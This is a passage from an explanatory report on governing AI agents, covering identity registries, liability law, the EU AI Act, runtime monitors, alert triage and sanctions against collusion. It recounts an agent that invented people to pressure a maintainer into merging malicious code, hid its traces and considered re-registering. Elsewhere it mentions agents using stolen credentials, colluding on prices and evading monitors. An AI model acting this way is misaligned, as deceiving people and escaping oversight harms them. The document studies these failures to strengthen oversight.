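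These tools mostly establish whether one piece of software may connect to another. Chan and colleagues point out that an OAuth token works with a single service, so it cannot link what an agent does on a marketplace to what it does at a bank, or link a sub-agent to its creator. Blycha and colleagues describe a bank's payments agent settling a payment with a corporate customer's treasury agent. The agents' tokens let them connect, but the credit agreement and each agent's limits are in documents that neither agent can read at that moment. If the companies later disagree about the payment, neither has a record of which agent made it and on what authority.

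Payment rules are even less settled. American Banker reported in October 2026 that banks had begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts. Jeff McMillan, formerly head of AI at Morgan Stanley, told the publication there were "no agreed standards yet for how a bank verifies an agent", for establishing what the customer authorised, or for who is liable. In July, an Asian payments association had said that the Asia-Pacific region had no agreed standard on liability when an agent exceeds its mandate. Both statements are cited by Blycha and colleagues, who are arguing for a new system, but the banks' decision to block agents is good evidence that they see a real problem. Blocking may also backfire if customers give agents their passwords, because the bank's log will then show only the customer.

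### Invented people and an open-source maintainer

The clearest case for agent identity in 2026 comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

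In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

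In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many. It works because people reasonably give more weight to a request that several others support. In AISI's tests, accounts also hid the opposite, several agents using the same accounts. One agent left accounts and instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. An account name therefore didn't show how many agents were involved or which of them had acted.

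AISI urges caution in interpreting the incident. Its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in runs without that fault. AISI does not yet know whether the agent understood that the people it was deceiving were real, and it has found no resulting harm. These details come from AISI's own account of its failure. AISI plans an independent review with METR and declined Scientific American's requests for an interview.

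If the project had accepted contributions and comments only from accounts tied to a verified person or a registered agent, the invented supporters would have had no influence. The maintainer could also have contacted AISI directly. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and ended all the runs within an hour.

But a rule requiring only agents to carry an ID would have failed, because this agent was posing as people. The project would have had to ask human contributors for proof as well, or give unverified accounts less weight, and either would burden volunteers and newcomers. The maintainer also stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. This supports keeping careful human review, though AISI says that in several cases human vigilance was all that kept the attempts from succeeding.

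### Whether the law needs new machinery

Courts already hold companies responsible for what their software does. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's false statements and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld trades that software had made at about 250 times the market rate, although nobody had foreseen them. The court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. Blycha and colleagues think this approach fits less well as agents' behaviour moves further from what their makers had in mind.

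Claims can also reach the companies that supply or develop the software. In 2024 an American court let a job applicant argue that Workday, whose software screens candidates, had acted as the employers' agent. Blycha and colleagues also report that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had tested powerful models without adequate safeguards. That case could clarify how much responsibility a developer has for its agents.

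Unpredictable behaviour is not always a defence, because liability often depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the details were not. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how a Claude agent running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Nobody would have predicted the fish order, but an earlier trial at Anthropic's office had already shown that such an agent could waste money.

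Existing law could probably settle the curtain dispute. The manager authorised only $6,000, so the agent had no actual authority to spend more. But apparent authority can also bind a principal, when its own words or conduct lead the other side to believe the agent may act for it. A hotel that sends out an agent with a verified account and no visible limit may have created that belief. If so, it would have to honour the order and could then try to recover the money from the software company.

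To decide this, a court would need the hotel's name, the manager's instruction and the sub-agent's log. The claim would also have to be worth the cost of suing. The workshop might sue over $25,000 but is unlikely to sue over $40, and a popular agent could make thousands of $40 mistakes.

Blycha and colleagues argue that courts will always be too slow for agents. They describe law as a loop in which people learn the rules, act, suffer the consequences and adjust. With an agent, the loop breaks because the penalty falls later on someone else, who cannot supervise every act. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would therefore apply some of the law in software before the agent acts. An independent registry would record each agent and the legal person behind it. The hotel's contracts and spending limits would be written both in ordinary language and in a form a computer can execute. Before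 each act the rules cover, a "legal interlock" would allow it, deny it, escalate it or forward it for a decision elsewhere.

AULA would have handled the curtain order well. The interlock on the hotel's side would have blocked a $60,000 purchase, and the sub-agent could not have acted until it was registered. But the workshop cannot make buyers install an interlock. It can only refuse unregistered agents, and if a tenth of agents are registered, it would have to turn away the other nine-tenths. It is also much easier to program a spending limit than to judge automatically whether the curtains are of "reasonable quality".

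The design has ten main components but no published test results. When the proposal appeared in November 2026, simulations comparing it with existing controls were still running. The proposal also overstates its case against the courts, since a judgment that takes months can still make someone pay. AULA would add prevention and better evidence, but ordinary IDs and credentials could supply much of both without turning large parts of the law into software. Blycha and colleagues are more convincing when they say that AI companies should not run the registry, because nobody should judge their own case.

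Hadfield and Koh also think that agents need new institutions, but they leave the design more open. They describe two ways to make someone accountable. The law could require every agent that makes contracts to have a registered person or firm that answers for everything it does. In the curtain case, the hotel would owe the money even if it could not have prevented the order, which is stricter than most liability rules today. Or the law could make the agent a legal person, as a company is, with assets that a court can seize. The workshop could then recover its loss only if the agent had $25,000 of its own. Unless the law also set a minimum for those assets, the hotel could give each agent $100 and limit its risk to that amount.

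Hadfield and other co-authors have argued that agents should also be able to consult such institutions as they work, and should help enforce the rules by refusing to deal with those who break them. People already do this when they stop trading with a firm that ignores court orders. The workshop's agent might look up the hotel, find an unpaid judgment against it and ask for a deposit before anyone cuts the fabric. Such a sanction costs so little that agents could use it even for $40 mistakes.

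A bad record would work only if it belonged to the hotel, because the hotel can replace an agent with a fresh copy in seconds. Hadfield and Koh also ask how long records should last. A permanent blacklist would punish an accident for ever, and buyers might all choose the same few agents with long, clean histories. Agents would also need a reliable source for the rules, since at least one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face carried on partly because its peers did.

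### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

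These duties do not apply yet. In June 2026 the EU gave final approval to delaying them until 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as education and justice, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Even after those dates, Article 14 would not cover the curtain agent, because buying furnishings is not a high-risk use. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended use, which for a general-purpose agent can change with the next instruction. If the manager asked the same agent to shortlist applicants for a cleaning job, it would be doing high-risk work. The hotel might then take on a provider's duties because it had changed the system's purpose.

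Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act suits agents at all. Its rules rest on the unstated assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each company in the supply chain has a distinct role. They also think its approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems built to work largely without people. The problem is worse when agents interact, because the hotel's overseer can stop the hotel's agent but cannot see or control the workshop's. Both agents may look normal until they deal with each other.

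In the Act's defence, Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's autonomy and does not require a person to approve every step. Technical standards could therefore count automatic spending limits and alerts as part of that oversight. The duty to appoint a competent overseer would also help investigators, who would at least know whom to question first.

### Privacy, cost and evasion

Agent IDs would reduce people's anonymity online. Chan and colleagues warn that this could expose people to harassment and discourage them from whistleblowing or expressing new ideas. Criminals could also use a leaked log of agents' activity to find agents worth attacking. Requiring IDs only for payments and contracts would avoid much of this risk. A hotel already gives its name when it signs a contract, but someone whose agent is reading about an illness should not have to identify themselves.

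The computing cost of checking agents' identities is probably small. If 1% of the billion decisions that Anthropic's agents made in August had needed a registry check, that would have been about four checks a second. It would cost more to verify people and companies, replace stolen IDs and settle disputes. Someone also has to decide which actions need an identity, since linking every mouse click to a person is probably infeasible. Large platforms that already verify their customers could run such a system most cheaply, which might make them the gatekeepers for everyone else's agents.

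Evasion is the hardest objection to answer. A criminal who runs a freely available model on a private computer will not register it, or will use a stolen ID. Number plates have the same weakness but are still useful, because most drivers have them and police can stop a car without one. Registered sellers and banks could likewise refuse unregistered agents, but those agents could still attack anyone who did not check.

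In the two incidents of July 2026, by contrast, neither OpenAI nor AISI was trying to hide. Both would probably have followed a registration rule, but their agents used stolen credentials or invented people. An ID doesn't protect against an agent that can leave it out or replace it, so the organisation's network would have to attach the ID to everything its agents send and block traffic leaving by any other route. Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents their own block of internet addresses, which could serve this purpose. Hugging Face and the open-source maintainer could then have seen where the traffic came from, whatever names the agents were using.

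## Limits and monitors that work at machine speed

An ID shows who is behind an agent's action but does not stop the action. When agents act faster than people can follow, a supervisor can slow them down until people can keep up, or let them run at full speed and have software supervise them. Stock exchanges do both. Circuit breakers halt trading to give people time to think, and pre-trade limits block bad orders automatically.

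### Capping the number of agents

Davenport (2026) argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that large swarms of agents working together "should be outlawed". He thinks that agents need a human in the loop and that people can keep track of "perhaps fewer than ten". He does not accept other agents as monitors.

Many organisations could work within such a limit, since the median organisation in Nudge Security's customer data had seven agents. The limit would constrain those that run thousands at once, such as OpenAI, which used about 10,000 agents to work on a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow and announced a solution in September.

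A simple formula can estimate how much a cap on the number of agents would slow a job. If *N* agents work *N*^λ times as fast as one, λ measures how well the job divides. At λ = 1, twice as many agents finish in half the time. At lower values, adding agents helps less because they get in each other's way. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms running GPT-5.6 Sol. Going from 10,000 agents to ten would then make the job take 32 to 126 times as long, so a three-day job would take between three months and just over a year. It would also need much less computing, about 950 to 3,800 agent-days instead of 30,000. These figures are rough because they apply Ord's estimate to a far larger swarm and a different model.

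Most of the evidence suggests that capping the number of agents on a team would make it slower but not much less able. According to Understanding AI, the largest gain in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 came between one agent and ten. A hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty in two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, concludes that extra agents add speed but help much less with harder problems. However, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams outscored single agents even when the single agents had plenty of time, and that the single agent failed one task altogether. This result is stronger evidence against a cap of one agent than against a cap of ten.

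Deciding what the cap should count is harder. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* describes a hospital whose agents retrieve patient records and coordinate admissions, which seems harmless with almost any number of agents. OpenAI never meant the agents that attacked Hugging Face to be a swarm, so a ban on deliberately built swarms would not have covered them. A cap on all the agents an organisation runs would have, but it would also have stopped the hospital. Neither rule would help with tacit collusion, which is easiest with only two sellers.

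### Slowing agents down

A rate limit restricts how many actions an agent can take in a given time. It would have stopped Knight Capital's router, but a separate limit on each agent works poorly against a swarm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged only about ten actions each per day against the company, so a limit loose enough for ordinary work would not have affected them. The limit has to apply to the whole group, so someone has to know which agents belong to it.

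Another option is to let agents work at full speed until they try to do something serious. Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, an opinion article, proposes tying safeguards to an agent's authority. An agent that summarises memos would face few controls, while one that can spend money or change infrastructure would need rate limits, a reliable way to shut it down, and human approval for high-impact actions. Such rules are more practical than ones based on a model's intelligence, because it is much easier for an inspector to check whether an agent has access to a payment system than whether it is cleverer than a person.

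Requiring approval for irreversible actions is probably the most useful of these limits. A coding agent could edit a branch without asking, since anyone can undo the edits, but would need approval before deleting the customer database. The hard cases are actions that each look reversible or trivial but add up to something serious.

### Economies with a border

Limits can also apply to the markets where agents trade. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents deal with one another. Such an economy can arise by design or by accident, and it can be more or less permeable, depending on how much it and the human economy affect each other. The researchers expect that without deliberate action, it will arise by accident and be very permeable.

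Giving agents their own currency can make the border between their markets and ordinary ones less permeable. Suppose a company's agents buy data and computing time from other agents with credits, and an exchange converts at most $50,000 of each company's credits into dollars per day unless a person approves more. Agents could then trade thousands of times a second, but a panic among them would reach ordinary markets slowly enough for people to respond. The border would protect outsiders better than the company itself, which would still lose $10 million if it had paid that much for credits that became worthless in a minute.

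Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a completely sealed economy would be useless, because agents eventually have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. The protection also weakens as more of the economy moves inside it, and no single company or government controls how permeable the border is. A firm whose agents accept the exchange limit may lose business to a rival whose agents spend dollars freely. Tomašev and colleagues expect similar pressure in bargaining, where users may want assistants that negotiate ever faster and more often to get them the best deal. Slowing agents down is therefore a collective action problem, because each participant may prefer a slower market but lose money by being the only slow one.

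### Rules for sequences of actions

The alternative to slowing agents down is a runtime monitor, software that examines their actions as they happen and can flag, delay or block them. The simplest monitors check one action at a time. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that this misses the violations companies care about most. An agent's job may include both reading a confidential database and emailing a client, but an agent that reads the database and then emails the client may have leaked a secret. Ordinary access control grants or refuses each permission separately, so it can't allow both actions but forbid them in that order.

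Kaptein and colleagues call an agent's steps so far its path, and they define a policy as a function of four inputs:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ)

*A* is the agent's identity and registered details, *P* is its path, *s*\* is its proposed next action, and Σ is a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have done. The result is the probability that the proposed action would break the rule.

Suppose a company labels its files from 0 (public) to 10 (most secret). The policy tracks the highest label the agent has read and, when the agent tries to send anything outside the company, divides that label by ten. An agent that has read only a level-3 file gets a score of 0.3 for sending an email, while one that has read a level-9 file gets 0.9 for sending the same email. The monitor can do this quickly because it only has to store a few running values, such as the highest label and whether a person has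 approved the task, instead of rereading the path each time.

The shared record matters when a violation involves two agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a deal and then asks a trading agent for help with a task. Each agent has permission for everything it does, but their exchange combines information that the bank must keep separate. Only a monitor with a record of both agents' actions can block the request.

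A policy must be deterministic, always giving the same score for the same inputs, so that an auditor can replay a decision months later and check it. A language model might answer differently the second time, so Kaptein and colleagues treat its verdict as another step on the path rather than the policy itself. They treat human approval the same way. A policy can require approval and specify what the reviewer sees, but approval alone is a weak check because the agent may already have broken a rule before it asks.

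If several policies apply, the framework combines their scores into the probability that the action breaks at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Scores of 0.3 and 0.2 combine to give 0.44, but the formula is correct only if the risks are independent. If twenty policies all measure the same 5% risk, it gives 64% when the true figure is still 5%, so a company that keeps adding similar rules will get more alarms without being in more danger. The framework's measure of total risk counts only the score at each task's last step, so an agent that emailed a secret file and then tidied its folders would finish with a score of zero. Counting the highest score at any step would fix this.

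A monitor can prevent an action only if it sits between the agent and its tools. If the agent runs on another company's service that provides only logs, the monitor can detect violations but not stop them. Even a well-placed monitor may miss some actions, because an agent that can write code might reach a tool by another route. Kaptein and colleagues call this an open problem. Their paper is conceptual, with no experiments, and at least two of its authors work for the company Kyvvu.

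### When every check passes and the bank still breaks the rule

Some violations don't appear in any single path. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) proves that every part of a lending system can pass its own check while the system as a whole breaks a fairness rule. The researchers work at Santander's AI laboratory but do not say that the bank uses such a system.

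Their proof concerns two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy on average, one with long credit histories and one with short ones. A short history makes the estimate less certain, so a cautious agent subtracts more points from it. Suppose true scores in both groups average 650 with a standard deviation of 50. The agent subtracts 10 points for a long history and 30 for a short one, and approves anyone whose adjusted score is at least 640. It approves half of the first group but only about 34% of the second. Because the agent applies the same cutoff to everyone, it always passes the local check, which tests whether applicants with the same adjusted score receive the same decision.

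A single agent could cause this gap, so the proof is more about a weak check than about combining agents. With a small change to the example, the gap comes from the combination. Suppose the bank requires the approval rate for people with short histories to be at least 80% of the rate for everyone else. One agent screens the applications, and a second decides on those that get through. At each stage, people with short histories pass at 85% of the others' rate, so both agents comply. Over both stages, the ratio is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, which breaks the bank's rule.

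Looking at any one application would not reveal the problem, because no step in it is forbidden. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose monitoring all the decisions together and comparing their distribution with the one the bank expected. Their measure is 1 when the two distributions match and 0 when they do not overlap. In a simulation they built, it gave an earlier warning than a monitor that waited for a prohibited outcome. They have not tested it in a working bank. They say it would help only if the agents' important actions all pass through the controls, the bank can measure the fairness rule, and the response comes before serious harm.

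### A thousand false alarms a day

Even an accurate monitor can produce more alerts than people can review. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. The monitor detects 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 112 is real. Reviewing them all at five minutes each takes 84 hours, more than ten people can do in an eight-hour day.

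There are about 100,000 harmless actions for every harmful one, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 100 false alarms per harmful action. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about nine actions in a million, roughly 110 times fewer than it does.

The table shows what happens if the company changes who or what looks at the alerts. A second, slower automated check passes on 90% of the real alerts. It also passes on 5% of the false alerts if it makes different mistakes from the first monitor, or 50% if it makes similar ones. The last row assumes that 1% of all actions are irreversible, including five of the ten harmful ones.

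| Arrangement | Cases people read per day | Hours per day | Harmful actions caught, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read every alert | 1,009 | 84 | 9 |
| Second check with different mistakes | 58 | 5 | 8.1 |
| Second check with similar mistakes | 508 | 42 | 8.1 |
| People read a random tenth of the alerts | 101 | 8 | 0.9 |
| No monitor, people read 1,000 random actions | 1,000 | 83 | 0.01 |
| Alerts on irreversible actions only | 15 | 1 | 4.5 |

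A good second check saves most of the work but misses about one more harmful action a day. Reading random actions without a monitor would find one harmful action every 100 days, although it could still help with common problems such as sloppy code.

The company could also group the alerts by agent. If 10,000 agents take 100 actions each and the false alarms fall at random, only one or two agents will have three or more false alarms on a given day. An agent responsible for all ten harmful actions would have about nine alerts and would stand out. But if ten agents took one harmful action each, their alerts would look like all the others. In practice, false alarms also cluster, because an agent with an unusual job may set off the same rule all day.

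Blocking actions automatically would save the reviewers' time, but about 1,000 harmless actions would fail each day. Some agents would wait or try again. Kaptein and colleagues warn that others may take a route nobody anticipated.

A large system has to be selective about which cases it sends to people. Anthropic reports that about 50 cases a week reach a person there, or about one in every 4.5 million decisions at August's rate. If monitors raised false alarms on 0.1% of decisions, the same agents would trigger more than 200,000 alerts a week. The small number of cases could mean that the filters are excellent or that they miss a lot.

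### An experiment with fines and suspensions

Monitors need a way to act on the violations they find. *Institutional AI* tested a set of automatic sanctions in simulated Cournot markets, where firms set quantities instead of prices. Each run had two firms and two products, and there were 90 runs under each set of rules. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with some pairs using the same model and others using two different ones.

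The experiment looked for market division, in which each firm takes one product and leaves the other to its rival. It compared the firms' specialisation and the concentration of each product's market with the levels expected under competition, then rated each run from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). The experiment was modelled on an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, in which each firm could make one product more cheaply than the other. With those costs, competing firms would each make 1.75 times as much of their cheaper product as of the other. Lin's agents often made about 16 times as much (80 units against 5), which would count as severe on this scale.

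The rules were set out in a governance graph, a public file that lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active. If it appears to be dividing the market, it moves to a warning, then a fine, then suspension. It can return to active when a sanction expires or, if it was fined, by behaving well. One program, the Oracle, examines public quantities and prices and opens a case when it finds evidence of collusion. Another, the Controller, applies the sanction and records it in a log that nobody can edit. Neither program changes what a firm decides to produce. Each round, the firm receives a notice of its status, the penalties and how to recover.

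The sanctions are meant to make collusion unprofitable, which requires

p × S ≥ gain from colluding

where *p* is the chance that the evidence leads to a sanction and *S* is what the sanction costs the firm. *Institutional AI* states the gain per round but the chance per monitoring window. If collusion earns an extra $100 a round, a window lasts ten rounds and the chance of a sanction is 25%, the sanction has to cost $4,000, not $400.

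With no rules, the average rating was 3.1 and half the runs were severe. With the governance graph, the average fell to 1.8 and five of 90 runs (5.6%) were severe. A written prohibition in the prompt brought no reliable improvement, although Keppo and colleagues' trials showed that prohibitions can work. The graph worked across several models and didn't depend on the firms' willingness to obey.

An average of 1.8 is still close to "moderate" on the experiment's scale. Unlike firms under the written prohibition, firms under the graph both faced real fines and received fresh notices every round, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. A prohibition repeated each round, alongside the firm's recent behaviour, might have done better than a fixed one.

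The ratings would also miss collusion in which both firms cut production of both products by the same proportion. Prices would rise, but the run would be rated 0 because the firms would look no more specialised, and the markets no more concentrated, than under competition. Firms under sanctions for market division have a reason to switch to this kind of collusion, so a real market would need a second test for high prices. It would also need someone who can impose fines for legal conduct, such as an online marketplace that writes them into its terms.

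### What carries over from human cartels

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the measures people use against cartels into five groups: sanctions, rewards for confessing or reporting, monitoring, market design and governance. It argues that all five have versions for AI agents.

Sanctions have the most direct equivalents for AI agents. A platform can lower an agent's score, take away its tools or memory, restrict it to low-value deals, or ban it. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2024 simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs lost reward whenever they charged more than the market average. Collusion fell close to zero as the penalty grew, but those programs were still learning by trial and error. A language model that has finished training does not automatically learn from a fine, although it may respond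 if told about it.

Leniency programmes rely on conspirators not trusting each other. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion, but MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Under a similar programme for AI agents, the first agent to report and hand over its logs would escape punishment, and later ones would get smaller reductions. Idowu and colleagues think this would be especially effective against tacit collusion. I doubt it, because tacit colluders have no secret agreement to reveal. Leniency also requires that conspirators might act differently from each other, and two copies of one model in the same position may both confess or both keep quiet.

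Changing the market's design may carry over best to AI agents, because it doesn't require finding a culprit. With sealed bids, a cartel member can undercut the others, who won't notice until it is too late to respond. Regulators also sometimes limit what rivals can learn about one another. In a case on container shipping, the European Commission made companies stop announcing price rises they weren't committed to. Hiding past prices also weakened collusion among Keppo and colleagues' agents. But hiding prices also makes it harder for customers to find the best deal.

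Several methods for policing people work poorly on AI agents. Investigators can trace a human cartel to the people who made the decisions, but Idowu and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show which part of a model's training produced collusion. Bans and bad records have to follow the owner, because a developer can bring back a banned model with slight changes. Platforms may also mistakenly punish useful cooperation, such as two delivery agents sharing a van. Rotating inspectors stops them from growing too close to the firms they inspect, but it achieves nothing if the replacement is another copy of the same model.

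### When agents belong to different organisations

Most of these controls are designed for settings where one organisation can impose them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, provides a framework for settings where no single organisation can. It distinguishes three tiers by the minimum shared governance that the agents can count on. The table adds which of the controls discussed so far could work in each tier.

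| Tier | Example | Who can set rules | Controls that could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | An insurer's own agents process its claims | The insurer | Caps, rate limits, path policies, shutdown |
| Federated governance | Several companies' agents trade on one marketplace | The members, by agreement | Shared sanctions, sealed bids, joint incident records |
| Open environment | Agents deal with strangers over the public internet | Nobody alone | Limits on one's own agents, refusal to deal with unidentified ones |

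The framework's main lesson is that an organisation can use fewer of the controls as its agents cross more boundaries. When only its own agents are involved, an insurer can check every agent's path before a payment. On a shared marketplace, it knows the full path only of its own agents, so it can't apply a policy that depends on what a competitor's agent has read. The marketplace's members could pool their logs, but the logs may contain trade secrets, and sharing too much information can lead competitors to form a cartel, even if they shared it to prevent one.

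Reid and colleagues want companies to identify the tier before they decide whether to deploy agents. They point out risks to policymakers that no existing organisation can control, but make no policy recommendations. Their framework covers agents that belong to organisations and does not directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents.

A system can also change tiers without anyone deciding it should. The agents in OpenAI's July tests were formally under singular governance, since OpenAI ran them all. Once they reached Hugging Face, they were in an open environment, where OpenAI's internal rules gave Hugging Face no protection. A company that plans only for the tier it intends will be unprepared if the system's isolation fails.

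### Objections to supervision by software

A monitor may share the weaknesses of the agents it watches. Wijk and colleagues used AI analysts running on a model that had taken part in the attack, and the analysts tended to side with the agents. Using a different company's model may reduce this problem, though models trained on similar data can still make similar mistakes.

Kaptein and colleagues' deterministic policies are a better answer where they apply, because an agent can't argue its way past a spending limit. But these rules still depend on their inputs. If a language model labels which files are secret, a rule that relies on those labels will apply the model's mistakes. Agents that can tell how a monitor works may also learn to avoid it. It therefore seems sensible to use fixed rules for money, access and deletion, where they are easy to write, and to keep language models for cases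 that need interpretation.

Rules that software can change are a separate worry. In De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues' design, some policies change with experience, and agents that comply can earn more autonomy. If software may raise a limit by 2% a week without approval, the limit will nearly triple in a year, although no single change looks important. The design does require versioned amendments that auditors can check, and it sends exceptions to accountable people. *Institutional AI* goes further and fixes the rules for the whole run, with a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them.

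But fixed rules go out of date, and an organisation under attack may need to change them within minutes. A reasonable compromise is to let software tighten a limit immediately but require a person to loosen it. Tightening can also do harm, for example if a bank's software suddenly stops lending to a whole group, so a person should review those changes soon afterwards.

The oldest objection is that a monitor needs supervision too, and so does any monitor assigned to supervise it. Davenport proposes keeping the number of agents small enough for people to do the supervising. For anyone unwilling to accept that limit, the best reply is that checking a monitor can take much less work than doing its job. If a deterministic monitor applied its rules wrongly in 1% of decisions, an auditor who replayed 300 random decisions would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

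Replaying decisions shows whether the monitor followed its rules, but not whether the rules catch the harm they are meant to. Staff can test this by planting harmless violations among the agents' actions. If the monitor finds 90 out of 100, its true detection rate for violations of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. These tests don't measure how well the monitor detects kinds of harm that nobody thought of.

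Planted cases would also give the reviewers practice. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues treat people's ability to oversee the system as something an organisation has to maintain, like its software. A reviewer who sees 111 false alarms for every real one will soon expect the next alert to be false, and may silently approve it, as the overloaded code reviewers did.
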